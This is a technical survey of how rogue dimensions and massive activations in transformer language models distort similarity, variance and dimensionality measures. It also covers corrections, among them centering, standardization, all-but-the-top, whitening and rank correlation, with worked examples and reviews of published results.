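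The tokenizers of GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 do not add a beginning-of-sequence token by default, so a noun at the start of a sentence can be the first token. If one English sentence in ten began with a recorded single-token word, first tokens would make up about 1.5% of the sample. A value of 8,000 at those tokens would give the coordinate a variance of nearly one million, which would be more than enough for one principal component to dominate.

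This would explain most of the table. The three models in which one component accounts for 90% of the variance have tokenizers that add nothing at the start of the input, while Llama 3, Gemma 2 and BERT add a special token there. OLMo-2 may have small values for a different reason. It applies RMSNorm to the output of its attention blocks, and a similar change greatly reduced massive activations in models trained by Sun, Canziani and colleagues.

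The explanation remains an inference, because Li and Subramani do not mention the beginning-of-sequence token when they describe how they extracted the activations. Delisle and Tan's results support it for Llama-3.1-8B, where the top component stopped dominating once they left out the first position. In Qwen-2.5-7B the top component stayed dominant, so the first position is unlikely to be the whole explanation for the Qwen2.5 family. A direct test would repeat the survey on every model with and without the beginning-of-sequence token, and report the first position separately each time.

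## How rogue dimensions distort similarity and variance measures

Cosine similarity is a sum with one term per coordinate, so we can easily calculate how much each coordinate, including a rogue dimension, contributes to it.

### One coordinate's contribution to a cosine

The cosine of two vectors $u$ and $v$ is

$$\cos(u,v) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} c_i(u,v), \qquad c_i(u,v) = \frac{u_i v_i}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

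where $c_i$ is the contribution of coordinate $i$.

The last layer of XLNet, with its coordinate that averages 180, gives realistic numbers. Suppose that this coordinate equals exactly 180 in both vectors, and that the other 767 vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 0.77. The squared length of each vector is then about

$$180^2 + 767 \times 0.77^2 = 32{,}400 + 455$$

The products of the ordinary coordinates cancel out on average, so the cosine is about 32,400/32,855, or 0.986, which makes two otherwise unrelated tokens look almost identical.

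A far smaller value would also have a large effect. If the coordinate equals $A$, the average cosine is $A^2/(A^2+455)$, which reaches 0.5 when $A$ is about 21. In general, with $d$ coordinates, the average cosine reaches 0.5 when the rogue coordinate is $\sqrt{d-1}$ times the standard deviation of an ordinary coordinate, or about 28 times for 768 coordinates and 64 times for 4,096.

The large coordinate also compresses the range of cosine similarities. If two closely related tokens have a cosine of 0.8 over their ordinary coordinates, their cosine over all coordinates is 0.997, only 0.011 higher than for two unrelated tokens.

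### The 2021 measurements

Timkey and van Schijndel measured these contributions in GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, using versions with 12 layers and 768 coordinates. They ran 85,000 tokens of English Wikipedia through each model in passages of 128 tokens and drew 500,000 random pairs of tokens. For each layer, they divided each coordinate's average contribution by the average cosine to get its share. If all coordinates contributed equally, each share would be 0.13%.

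They then removed the 1, 3 or 5 coordinates with the largest average contributions, recalculated the cosines and correlated them with the original ones. The squared correlation, $r^2$, is close to 1 if the remaining coordinates still explain which pairs are more similar than others, and close to 0 if the removed coordinates determined this almost alone.

| Model and layer | Average cosine | Share of top coordinate | Share of top three | $r^2$ without top one | $r^2$ without top three |
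|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-2, 11 | 0.640 | 27.5% | 80.9% | 0.967 | 0.352 |
| GPT-2, 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 97.2% | 0.819 | 0.232 |
| BERT, 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 88.9% | 0.046 | 0.048 |
| BERT, 12 | 0.370 | 68.6% | 69.6% | 0.213 | 0.214 |
| RoBERTa, 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 94.5% | 0.566 | 0.301 |
| XLNet, 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 99.7% | 0.124 | 0.150 |
| XLNet, 12 | 0.884 | 97.3% | 97.8% | 0.028 | 0.024 |

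In XLNet's last layer, one of the 768 coordinates accounts for nearly all of the average similarity and nearly all of the differences between pairs. In GPT-2's layer 11, three coordinates have almost equal shares, so removing only one changes little.

Timkey and van Schijndel found little of this distortion in Word2Vec and GloVe, two older methods that give each word a single vector regardless of context. The largest shares were 3% and 10%, respectively, and $r^2$ stayed at 0.93 or higher even without the top five coordinates. In the transformers, the distortion was generally worst in the later layers.

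The printed $r^2$ values for removing three and five coordinates are identical in every layer of all four transformers. One column is probably a copy of the other, so the last column above could actually show the results for removing five coordinates. The results for removing one coordinate do not have this problem.

### Why a high average and a distorted ranking are different problems

The top coordinate contributes a similar share of the average cosine similarity in GPT-2's layer 12 (76%) and BERT's layer 11 (88%). But the $r^2$ between pairwise cosine similarities computed with and without that coordinate is 0.819 in GPT-2 and 0.046 in BERT. As in GPT-2, a coordinate can raise the average without determining which pairs are most similar.

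As in the earlier example with a constant 100, a perfectly constant coordinate raises the average but leaves the differences between pairs to the ordinary coordinates. If it has a large value $A$ in both vectors, and $x$ and $y$ are the remaining parts of those vectors, then

$$\cos(u,v) \approx 1 - \frac{\lVert x-y\rVert^2}{2A^2}$$

The ranking can still change somewhat, because the cosine now depends on the distance between $x$ and $y$, and therefore on their lengths as well as their directions. In the example with 180, removing the constant coordinate would give an $r^2$ of about 0.5 if the ordinary coordinates were Gaussian. A moderate $r^2$ such as RoBERTa's 0.566 therefore does not prove that the removed coordinate varies. Values of 0.046 and 0.028 are much harder to explain if the coordinate is constant.

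Now suppose that the coordinate equals 180 for most tokens but 20 for some others. Pairs with 180 in both vectors have an average cosine of 0.986, mixed pairs average 0.68, and pairs with 20 in both average 0.47. The ordinary coordinates are equally unrelated in all three cases, so the differences reflect only the large coordinate.

The average contribution can miss a varying coordinate altogether. For two tokens drawn independently, it equals

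$$\mathbb{E}[c_i] = \left(\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{u_i}{\lVert u\rVert}\right]\right)^2$$

so the coordinate from the earlier example that switches between +100 and −100 contributes nothing on average. Because Timkey and van Schijndel ranked coordinates by their average contribution, their removal test would overlook such a coordinate. The average of $u_i^2/\lVert u\rVert^2$, the coordinate's share of the squared length, finds both kinds.

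### First tokens and periods

Timkey and van Schijndel plotted the highest-variance coordinate of each layer over 10,000 tokens to see what the rogue dimensions responded to. The values often formed separate clusters for the first token of the passage and for periods. In layers 2–11 of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, the average cosine similarity between two first tokens was above 0.99. For tokens in other positions, the average was 0.623 in GPT-2 and 0.564 in RoBERTa.

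A high cosine in these layers can therefore mean only that both tokens came first in their texts. This matters when comparing groups that differ in position, such as a word at the start of a text and the same word later on. In GPT-2 and XLNet, the coordinates that dominated late-layer similarity had almost no effect on predictions in the ablations described earlier, so cosine similarity was a poor guide to what the model used to make its predictions.

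### A different reading of anisotropy

These results changed how an influential earlier study is interpreted. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured anisotropy as the average cosine similarity between the vectors of randomly chosen words in BERT, GPT-2 and the older network ELMo. In GPT-2, this average was roughly 0.6 in layers 2–8 and almost 1 in the last layer. Ethayarajh concluded that the vectors of all words lie in a narrow cone, and suggested that this was inherent to context-dependent vectors or at least a by-product of them.

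When Timkey and van Schijndel repeated the analysis without the five coordinates that contributed most to the average cosine similarity, the average was at most 0.25 in every layer of all four transformers. The vectors point in similar directions mainly because of a few coordinates, and the rest of the space is much closer to isotropic.

Ethayarajh had also measured the cosine similarity between vectors of the same word in different contexts, subtracting the average for random words as a baseline. The result was close to zero in GPT-2's last layer, which seemed to mean that a word's vector there depended almost entirely on context. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed the five coordinates, vectors of the same word were clearly more similar than vectors of random words in every layer.

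Subtracting a baseline does not solve the problem because the scale stays compressed. In the example with 180, even two closely related vectors would score only 0.011 after the subtraction, which looks like almost no similarity.

Ethayarajh also found that, on average, a single fixed vector could explain less than 5% of the variance in a word's vectors. Timkey and van Schijndel did not retest this figure, but it should be checked in the same way. It is calculated by subtracting the variance that one principal component explains among random words, and a high-variance coordinate can inflate that baseline too.

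### Euclidean distance

Euclidean distance ignores constant coordinates, because it uses only differences:

$$\lVert u-v\rVert^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{d}(u_i-v_i)^2$$

Over random pairs, the squared difference in coordinate $i$ averages $2s_i^2$, where $s_i$ is the coordinate's standard deviation. Each coordinate's share of the average squared distance therefore equals its share of the total variance.

Timkey and van Schijndel repeated the removal test with Euclidean distance, ranking coordinates by variance. In GPT-2's layer 9, $r^2$ was 0.990 without the top coordinate but only 0.002 without the top three. For cosine similarity in the same layer, it was 0.490 without the top three. Massive activations at the first token are a likely reason for the difference. In passages of 128 tokens, only about 1.6% of random pairs combine a first token with a later one, but their distances can be many times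 larger than the rest. Cosine similarity always lies between −1 and 1, which limits the influence of such pairs.

BERT showed the opposite pattern. Removing the highest-variance coordinate left $r^2$ for Euclidean distance at 0.925 or higher through layer 9, although cosine similarity had already become unreliable. A coordinate with a large mean and moderate variation would produce this result. If its mean is $m$ and it deviates from the mean by $a$ at one token and $b$ at the other, its product in the cosine is

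$$(m+a)(m+b) = m^2 + m(a+b) + ab$$

A large mean in one coordinate distorts cosine similarity more than distance, because the mean multiplies the deviations in a dot product but cancels when one vector is subtracted from another. For example, if vectors have one coordinate with mean 20 and standard deviation 3, plus 767 independent Gaussian coordinates with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the first coordinate causes about three-quarters of the variation in cosine similarity but only about 10% of the variation in squared distance.

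Timkey and van Schijndel's Euclidean results for RoBERTa and XLNet are not usable because the printed values match the cosine results to three decimals in every layer, which is almost certainly a copying error. Their claim that a single coordinate accounts for all the variation of Euclidean distance in XLNet rests on those values.

### Representational similarity analysis

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) can compare two systems even if they have different numbers of coordinates. The researcher calculates the similarity or distance between every pair of inputs in each system, then correlates the two sets of values. Any distortion in the similarities therefore affects the comparison.

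Suppose two models share nothing except a coordinate that equals 100 at periods and 0 elsewhere, and one token in ten is a period. Each model also has 999 independent coordinates with standard deviation 1. The squared distance is about 12,000 between a period and another token, and about 2,000 for any other pair. The two models' squared distances have a correlation above 0.99, so the models look nearly identical. Even a rank correlation, which ignores the size of differences, would be about 0.44.

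Rogue dimensions can also hide a similarity if only one of the models has them, or if they respond to different tokens. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) warns more generally that features with unequal variance can make a comparison overestimate or underestimate how similar two systems are. In an experiment from *Representation biases* (2025), a small network learned to classify an easy and a hard feature of its input. The two features mattered equally for the task, but the easy one accounted for more of the variance. These experiments show that variance is a poor measure of a feature's importance even in networks far simpler than a language model, though they did not involve rogue dimensions.

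Rotating the coordinates onto their principal components does not help by itself. *No Universal Winner in Model Selection* (2025) found that this rotation leaves RSA with Euclidean distances unchanged, because rotation preserves distances. The result changes only if the researcher also drops or rescales some components.

Rogue dimensions may also explain why representations seem to get worse in late layers. Timkey and van Schijndel mention an earlier study that used RSA with a measure nearly equivalent to cosine similarity and found human-like judgments about the causes of events in the middle layers of GPT-2 but not in the final ones. The final layers may still have contained this information, with a few coordinates hiding it from the similarity measure, but Timkey and van Schijndel did not rerun the study to check.

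### Principal components and effective dimensionality

The top principal component always explains at least as much variance as any single coordinate. If one coordinate holds 70% of the variance, an approximation that reproduces only that coordinate explains 70%. A few components can therefore explain a high percentage of the variance without capturing the model's concepts.

Measures of effective dimensionality turn the list of variances into a single number. Besides the participation ratio, a common choice is the effective rank,

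$$\exp\!\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big)$$

where $p_k$ is the share of the $k$-th principal direction. Like the participation ratio, it falls to 1 if a single direction holds everything.

A massive activation at one token can have this effect on a whole passage. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved a lower bound on the share of the leading direction when the mean is not subtracted. Let $M$ be the squared length of the first token's vector and $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. Then

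$$p_1 \ge \frac{M+\alpha R}{M+R}$$

where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1 and measures how closely the other vectors align with the first. Even with $\alpha = 0$, the bound is close to 1 if the first token is long enough.

In the earlier example based on LLaMA2-7B, where the first token accounted for 98% of the variance in passages of 128 tokens, the bound is also about 0.98. The effective rank is then at most 1.2, however varied the other 127 tokens are.

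Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested the mechanism by removing the first feed-forward block's output at the first token in Llama 3 8B. The massive activation did not appear, and the entropy (the exponent in the effective rank formula) stayed at 0.4–0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. They interpret the usual drop in the middle layers as the model compressing information. The intervention shows that the massive activation causes the drop, but low entropy alone is weak evidence of compression, because one very long vector is enough to produce it.

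Combining many passages does not necessarily remove the effect. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that once a token has a massive activation, its vector keeps nearly the same direction across inputs and later layers. The first tokens of a thousand passages therefore mostly add to the same component.

A constant residual sink also lowers the effective dimensionality if the researcher does not subtract the mean. In the example with 180, the sink would give the leading direction a share of about 0.986.

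### Milder cases in newer models

The 2021 results are extreme, and the problem is much milder in some newer models. In *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models*, Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) compared eight Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, using the participation ratio and effective rank of their last layers. To check for outliers, they took 2,048 token vectors from 100 prompts and calculated each coordinate's share of the variance. The largest coordinate held about 9% on average (1% to 17% across models), and the top five together held about 19% (4% to 31%).

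They then capped those five coordinates at three standard deviations from the mean and recalculated both measures. The ranking of the eight models did not change, and neither did the relationship between these measures and performance on a symbolic pattern-completion task.

The check was fairly weak. If a coordinate equals 1,000 at one token in a hundred and 0 elsewhere, the cap reduces its variance from 9,900 to about 940. But if a coordinate switches between +88 and −88, every value is within one standard deviation of the mean and the cap changes nothing. The result suggests that rare extreme values did not affect the ranking, but it does not rule out an effect from coordinates that vary widely across most tokens. Removing or standardizing the five coordinates would have tested for both effects.

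A coordinate that holds only 9% of the variance can still strongly affect some measures. Suppose one of 1,000 uncorrelated coordinates holds 9% of the variance and the others share the rest equally. The participation ratio is then 112, compared with 999 without that coordinate. The effective rank falls less, to about 726, because it does not square the variance shares.

These percentages are also a poor guide to cosine similarity, since a coordinate with a large mean can dominate the cosine while contributing almost none of the variance. And they apply only to the last layer, where many models have already canceled their massive activations. Chakraborty and colleagues found that nearly all the variance in the middle layers of all eight models lay in a single direction, so the distortion there is likely to be much larger than in the last layer.

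## How to correct for them: centering, standardizing, removing, whitening

The right correction depends on why a coordinate dominates. Subtracting the mean removes a value that is the same at every token, but not one that swings between +88 and −88. Deleting a coordinate cannot remove a direction spread across thousands of coordinates. Stronger corrections handle more cases but discard more of the model's structure and usually need more data.

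The formulas below apply to a saved copy of the activations. Let $x$ be one token's vector at one layer, and let $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ be the mean and standard deviation of coordinate $j$ over a reference sample. Each layer needs its own $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$, but all groups in a comparison must share them. Centering examples with and without a property separately would make the difference between their means exactly zero.

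### Leaving out sink tokens

The mildest correction changes no activations. It drops the tokens with massive activations before computing anything else, so the mean becomes

$$\mu = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{t\in S} x_t, \qquad S = \{t : r_t < \tau\}$$

where $r_t$ is the ratio of a token's largest absolute value to its median one, and $\tau$ is a threshold between the ordinary tokens and the extreme ones.

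This step should come first because a single extreme token can distort the later steps. The earlier coordinate, which equals 1,000 at the first of 128 tokens and has a standard deviation of 1 across the rest, has a standard deviation of 88 across all of them. Dividing by 88 reduces the first token's value to about 11 but also shrinks the standard deviation across the other 127 tokens from 1 to 0.011, so the coordinate has little effect there. Without the first token, the divisor is 1 and the coordinate has as much effect as any other.

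Leaving tokens out is appropriate only when the study is not about them. A study of punctuation or the start of a text should instead analyze those tokens as a separate group. Leaving tokens out requires almost no data, but it does not correct for residual sinks.

### Subtracting the mean

Centering replaces $x$ with

$$\tilde{x} = x - \mu$$

and removes any constant value completely. It needs little data. The squared error of a mean over $N$ independent tokens is the total variance divided by $N$, so a thousand tokens leave an offset that is negligible for most purposes.

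After centering, cosine similarity compares how two tokens' activations differ from the mean activation, so the result depends on the text used to compute that mean. Centering also removes the mean, which matters if you want to study what all the tokens have in common.

Centering fails when the coordinate varies. In the earlier example, suppose the coordinate equals 180 at 90% of tokens and 20 at the other 10%. The mean is 164, so the centered values are +16 and −144. After centering, the average cosine is 0.98 between two tokens from the smaller group, 0.36 between two from the larger group, and −0.59 between tokens from different groups. Centering lowers the average over all pairs from about 0.93 to about 0.2, but one coordinate still determines which tokens look similar.

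### Standardizing

Standardization also divides by the standard deviation:

$$z_j = \frac{x_j - \mu_j}{\sigma_j}$$

In the last example, $\sigma_j$ is 48 for the large coordinate, so its values become 0.33 and −3. The squared length of a standardized vector is about 768 on average, and this coordinate now adds at most 9 to it.

Standardizing assumes that every coordinate deserves equal weight, which is convenient but untrue. If a coordinate's variance reflects its importance, standardizing erases that signal. It also magnifies the noise in coordinates that barely vary. When rounding has made a coordinate constant, $\sigma_j$ is zero and the division fails. A lower limit on $\sigma_j$, such as a hundredth of the layer's median, prevents this.

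Estimating the standard deviations takes more data than estimating the means, especially for heavy-tailed coordinates. The relative error of $\sigma_j$ is roughly

$$\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_j-1}{N}}$$

where $\kappa_j$ is the coordinate's kurtosis over tokens. With 1,000 independent tokens, the error is about 2% for a Gaussian coordinate and 18% for one with a kurtosis of 126.

Standardization cannot correct a direction spread evenly across many coordinates. In the earlier example with 4,096 coordinates, each coordinate has the same standard deviation, so dividing by it scales them all equally. The direction accounts for 65% of the variance both before and after.

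### Clipping

Clipping caps each value at $c$ standard deviations from the mean, usually with $c = 3$:

$$x'_j = \min\big(\max(x_j,\ \mu_j - c\,\sigma_j),\ \mu_j + c\,\sigma_j\big)$$

It assumes that extreme values are rare and that their exact size does not matter. Chakraborty and colleagues used it for their robustness check, but it could not have altered a coordinate that swings between two large values.

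Clipping can also miss rare extremes, because they inflate the standard deviation that sets the cap. With first tokens in the sample, the cap for the coordinate in the 128-token example is 7.8 + 3 × 88 = 272, or 272 times the ordinary variation. Using the median in place of the mean, and 1.48 times the median absolute deviation in place of $\sigma_j$, lowers the cap to about 3. Clipping erases differences among the values beyond the cap. It is also safe only on a saved copy, since clipping inside the forward pass can make training diverge.

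### Deleting or fixing named coordinates

If $K$ is the list of rogue dimensions, deleting them means setting

$$x'_j = 0 \quad \text{for } j \in K$$

and fixing them means setting $x'_j = m_j$, where $m_j$ is typically the coordinate's average. On centered data the two are the same. Both assume that the list is complete and that the coordinates on it contain nothing the study needs. They require only enough data to make the list.

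*"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) compares directions for negation extracted in four languages. In each Gemma model, one coordinate dominated the length of these directions, and in Gemma-3-4B and 12B it substantially raised the cosine between languages. The researchers therefore set it to zero before computing similarities. In Qwen and Llama, zeroing the largest coordinate changed the average cosine by at most 0.002, so this correction does not necessarily lower the similarity.

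Deletion is also common before centered kernel alignment (CKA), a measure of how similarly two sets of activations arrange the same inputs. If $X$ and $Y$ are centered matrices with one row per input, then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. For uncorrelated coordinates, each one's contribution to $\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F^2$ grows with the fourth power of its standard deviation. A coordinate with a standard deviation of 88 contributes about 60 million times as much as one with a standard deviation of 1. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) compares activations for clean and altered text after removing the same five coordinates from both, namely those with the highest variance on the clean text. Using one list for both sides keeps the comparison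 fair, but a coordinate that becomes extreme only on the altered text would stay in.

Adler and colleagues simulated the forward pass to predict the average vector of each common token, layer by layer, with attention replaced by its average over a corpus. Each predicted layer feeds the next, and normalization pools all coordinates, so a small relative error in a rogue dimension changes every other coordinate at the next step. To prevent this, they held the rogue dimensions at their corpus value. The table shows the average cosine between predicted and true vectors at the last layer, after centering.

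| Model | Coordinates fixed | Cosine, none fixed | Cosine, rogue dimensions fixed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-2 | 1.3% | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.1% | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Qwen-3-14B | 1.0% | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.3% | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.3% | 0.60 | 0.58 |

(Adler and colleagues put the share at 1% or less in every model, which is slightly too low for GPT-2, where they fixed 10 of 768 coordinates.)

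They call the correction modest, and it did not help in the Llama models, where the prediction errors had another source. It mattered more for a comparison between methods. In Qwen-3-14B, averaged over layers, their method scored 0.816 and a rival based on how often words occur together scored 0.258. With the rogue dimensions fixed, the scores were 0.826 and 0.498, so much of the rival's apparent weakness came from 53 coordinates. The correction also raised the relative error of their own method from 0.640 to 0.721.

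### Removing top principal components

Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, proposed subtracting the mean and then removing the $D$ leading principal components $u_1, \dots, u_D$:

$$x' = \tilde{x} - \sum_{i=1}^{D} (u_i \cdot \tilde{x})\,u_i$$

Unlike deletion, this works on directions that are not aligned with coordinates. Mu and Viswanath developed it for context-free word vectors such as Word2Vec and GloVe. The mean of these vectors was up to about half as long as a typical word's vector, and after centering, much of the remaining squared length lay in roughly 8 of 300 dimensions. Removing two or three components raised the correlation with human judgments of word similarity by an average of 1.7 points over seven datasets, though GloVe's score on one of them, RG65, fell from 76.96 to 74.36.

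Mu and Viswanath's printed formula has $x$ instead of $\tilde{x}$ inside the sum. This makes little difference for vectors with a small mean, but in a transformer it can reintroduce a large constant offset that centering was meant to remove. Suppose a coordinate has a mean of 180 and the top component lies along it. Centering gives $x_j - 180$, and subtracting $x_j$ from that, rather than $x_j - 180$, leaves −180 at every token.

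Removing the leading components makes sense only if they are a nuisance. Mu and Viswanath found that the top two encode word frequency to a significant degree, so removing them can help a study of meaning but discards information that a study of frequency needs. The property of interest can also be a leading component if it separates the examples widely enough, since two equally large groups whose means are $\Delta$ apart add a variance of $\Delta^2/4$ along the direction between them. Fitting the components on ordinary text, rather than on the labeled examples, reduces the risk of removing that property.

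Mu and Viswanath recommend choosing $D$ near $d/100$, which is 7 for GPT-2 and 41 for a stream with 4,096 coordinates. That is far more than necessary if only two or three directions dominate, so plotting the variances and stopping at the gap is safer. Dominant directions are easy to estimate because their variance stands out from sampling noise.

### Whitening

Whitening gives every direction the same variance and removes all correlations between coordinates. It starts from the covariance matrix

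$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{t}(x_t-\mu)(x_t-\mu)^\top = U\Lambda U^\top$$

whose diagonal contains the coordinates' variances and whose other entries show how pairs of coordinates vary together. The columns of $U$ are the principal components, and $\Lambda$ contains their variances. The whitened vector is

$$z = \Sigma^{-1/2}(x-\mu), \qquad \Sigma^{-1/2} = U\Lambda^{-1/2}U^\top$$

To compare two directions $a$ and $b$ in the whitened space, one need not transform them first. Their whitened cosine is

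$$\cos_w(a,b) = \frac{a^\top\Sigma^{-1}b}{\sqrt{(a^\top\Sigma^{-1}a)(b^\top\Sigma^{-1}b)}}$$

A direction with a variance of 7,750 gets a weight of 1/7,750 in these sums, whether it lies along one coordinate or is spread across all of them.

Because of this generality, whitening needs more data than the other corrections. For 4,096 coordinates, standardization requires estimating 4,096 standard deviations, while whitening requires estimating about 8.4 million variances and covariances. With $N$ samples, at most $N-1$ directions have an estimated variance above zero, so the estimated covariance matrix has no inverse if $N$ is smaller than $d$.

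Even with more samples than coordinates, estimation errors make whitening inflate some directions more than it shrinks others. Suppose the true variance is 1 in every direction and $N = 4d$. The estimated variances then range from about 0.25 to 2.25, by a standard result on random matrices. On new data, whitening inflates the directions with the lowest estimates to a variance of about 4, although their true variance is the same as that of the others. Whitening gives the largest weights to directions whose true variance is low, and these may contain mostly noise.

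The usual remedy, called ridge regularization, adds a small constant $\varepsilon$ to every variance:

$$\Sigma_{\text{reg}} = \Sigma + \varepsilon I$$

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, used this version to study why fine-tuning Qwen2.5-3B and 7B on harmless reasoning examples made them refuse fewer harmful requests. At each layer, they computed one direction from incorrect to correct reasoning and another from compliance to refusal. The whitened cosine between the two was positive in the early layers but negative from layer 10 onward in the 3B model and from layer 4 onward in the 7B model, where it reached −0.75 near the final layer. They conclude that improving reasoning pushes the activations away from refusal.

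Zhu and colleagues estimated the covariance from 600 prompts, for streams with 2,048 and 3,584 coordinates. At least 1,449 directions in the smaller model and 2,985 in the larger one therefore had an estimated variance of zero. With $\varepsilon = 10^{-3}$, each of these directions gets a weight of 1,000. If the true variance in such a direction is 0.1, the correct weight is only 10. Unless the two vectors lie almost entirely within the sampled directions, the cosine mostly reflects directions that the 600 prompts did not sample. Zhu and colleagues checked that the matrix could be inverted accurately by computer, but that does not show that the estimated variances are right. The negative sign may well be real, and repeating the calculation with several values of $\varepsilon$ and many more samples would test it.

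Another option is to shrink the covariance toward its own diagonal:

$$\Sigma_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\Sigma + \alpha\,\mathrm{diag}(\Sigma)$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives ordinary standardization, so a researcher with few samples can choose a larger $\alpha$ to only partly correct for the correlations.

*Training-Free Policy Violation Detection via Activation-Space Whitening in LLMs* (Rachmil, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) avoids low-variance directions. Because it has at most 80 examples of compliant answers for each category of company policy, it whitens only the 15 leading components and uses the length of the resulting vector to measure how unusual an answer is. The best of five models reached an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 86.0%, compared with 63.8% for a linear probe. This method is close to the opposite of all-but-the-top, since it keeps the leading components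 and discards the rest. If some of the 15 are rogue dimensions, whitening removes their extra weight, but they still contribute to the score.

Whitening equalizes variances but doesn't remove heavy tails. After whitening, a coordinate that is extreme at one token in 128 is still about 11 standard deviations from its mean at that token. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that whitened components are uncorrelated but not necessarily independent. They examined an earlier method for estimating how often a model produces a rare token. The method splits whitened activations into two parts and recombines parts from different texts as if they were independent. It tended to overestimate the probabilities, and they name the outliers that remain after whitening as one source of such distortion.

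### Rank correlation

Spearman's rank correlation replaces the $d$ values in each vector with their ranks from 1 to $d$ and correlates the ranks. Without ties, it is

$$\rho(x,y) = 1 - \frac{6\sum_j \big(R_j(x)-R_j(y)\big)^2}{d(d^2-1)}$$

where $R_j(x)$ is the rank of coordinate $j$ within $x$. A value of 180 and a value of 5 have the same effect if both are the largest in their vectors. A coordinate that always ranks first contributes about $3/d$ to the correlation, or 0.4% for 768 coordinates.

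The method needs no reference sample, so it works even for a single pair of vectors. It assumes that the information lies in how the coordinates rank by value, not in the size of the gaps between them. If many coordinates have moderately different means, unrelated tokens can still look alike, because their coordinates rank in a similar order. Ranking is also not linear, so the method yields no direction to use as a probe or steering vector.

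### What the word-similarity tests found

Timkey and van Schijndel tested four of these corrections, as well as uncorrected vectors, on BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet. They used four datasets with a total of 4,577 word pairs that people had rated for similarity or relatedness. They averaged each word's vectors over 200 to 500 Wikipedia sentences and measured how well the similarities between these averages agreed with the human ratings.

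Standardization worked best, improving agreement in every layer except the early ones of BERT. Centering also helped considerably in most cases, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue dimensions have exceptionally high variance. In those layers, one to three coordinates still determined the differences in cosine similarity after centering. Rank correlation helped in every layer of all four models, though often less than standardization or all-but-the-top.

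All-but-the-top, with seven components removed, worked well in general but poorly in the last layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2. In RoBERTa, removing only one component gave better results. In GPT-2's last layer, removing components did not significantly improve results, however many were removed.

After correction, the late layers matched human judgments about as well as the middle layers did, or better. Information about word meaning was still present toward the end of the network, although it had seemed to fade there in the uncorrected vectors.

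Sajjad, Alam and colleagues tested the same four models in *Effect of Post-processing on Contextualized Word Representations* (2021) and largely agree. Combining standardization with all-but-the-top worked best on word similarity and analogies. Scaling each vector to length 1 left the results unchanged to two decimals, which makes sense because it keeps every coordinate's share of the vector the same. Scaling each coordinate to the range from 0 to 1 made results worse. Standardization did worse than no correction in the lower layers of BERT and the last two layers of RoBERTa. Sajjad and colleagues suspect that the values in RoBERTa's last two layers vary so little that dividing by the standard deviation amplified noise.

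They also trained a small recurrent network on the vectors for six language-understanding tasks, where standardization alone worked best. When the task was to decide whether a sentence answers a question, standardization raised the score for XLNet's last layer from 66.6 to 82.2.

The two studies make standardization a sensible default, but their evidence comes from models with 768 coordinates, released in 2018 and 2019. Word-similarity ratings also test how well a representation captures word meaning, so a correction that does well on them could still remove information about position, frequency or some other property that a different study needs.

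### Mapping directions back to raw coordinates

A direction found in standardized activations has to go back to raw coordinates before anyone can use it in the model. The conversion depends on whether the direction measures activations or changes them. For a probe with weights $w_z$ and offset $b$,

$$w_z\cdot z + b = \sum_j \frac{w_{z,j}}{\sigma_j}\,x_j + \Big(b - \sum_j \frac{w_{z,j}\,\mu_j}{\sigma_j}\Big)$$

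so the raw weights are $w_z$ divided by $\sigma$, coordinate by coordinate, with the offset in brackets. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) uses this rule to rewrite probes so that they give identical scores on raw activations.

For a vector $v_z$ added in the standardized space,

$$z + v_z = \frac{(x + \sigma\odot v_z) - \mu}{\sigma}$$

so the raw vector is $v_z$ multiplied by $\sigma$. With both conversions, adding the vector changes the probe's score by the same amount in either space, because the two factors of $\sigma$ cancel:

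$$\frac{w_z}{\sigma}\cdot(\sigma\odot v_z) = w_z\cdot v_z$$

Suppose an ordinary coordinate has a standard deviation of 1, a rogue coordinate has a standard deviation of 100, and a direction is (1, 1) in standardized coordinates.

| Use | Conversion | Raw vector | Effect of the ordinary coordinate | Effect of the rogue coordinate |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Probe | Divide (correct) | (1, 0.01) | 1 | 1 |
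| Probe | None | (1, 1) | 1 | 100 |
| Probe | Multiply | (1, 100) | 1 | 10,000 |
| Added vector | Multiply (correct) | (1, 100) | 1 | 1 |
| Added vector | None | (1, 1) | 1 | 0.01 |
| Added vector | Divide | (1, 0.01) | 1 | 0.0001 |

A coordinate's effect is how much it makes the probe's score vary, or how many of its own standard deviations the added vector moves it. Using the wrong rule makes this effect wrong by a factor of $\sigma_j^2$, which is 10,000 here. The probe's score then depends almost entirely on the rogue dimension, while the added vector barely moves that dimension.

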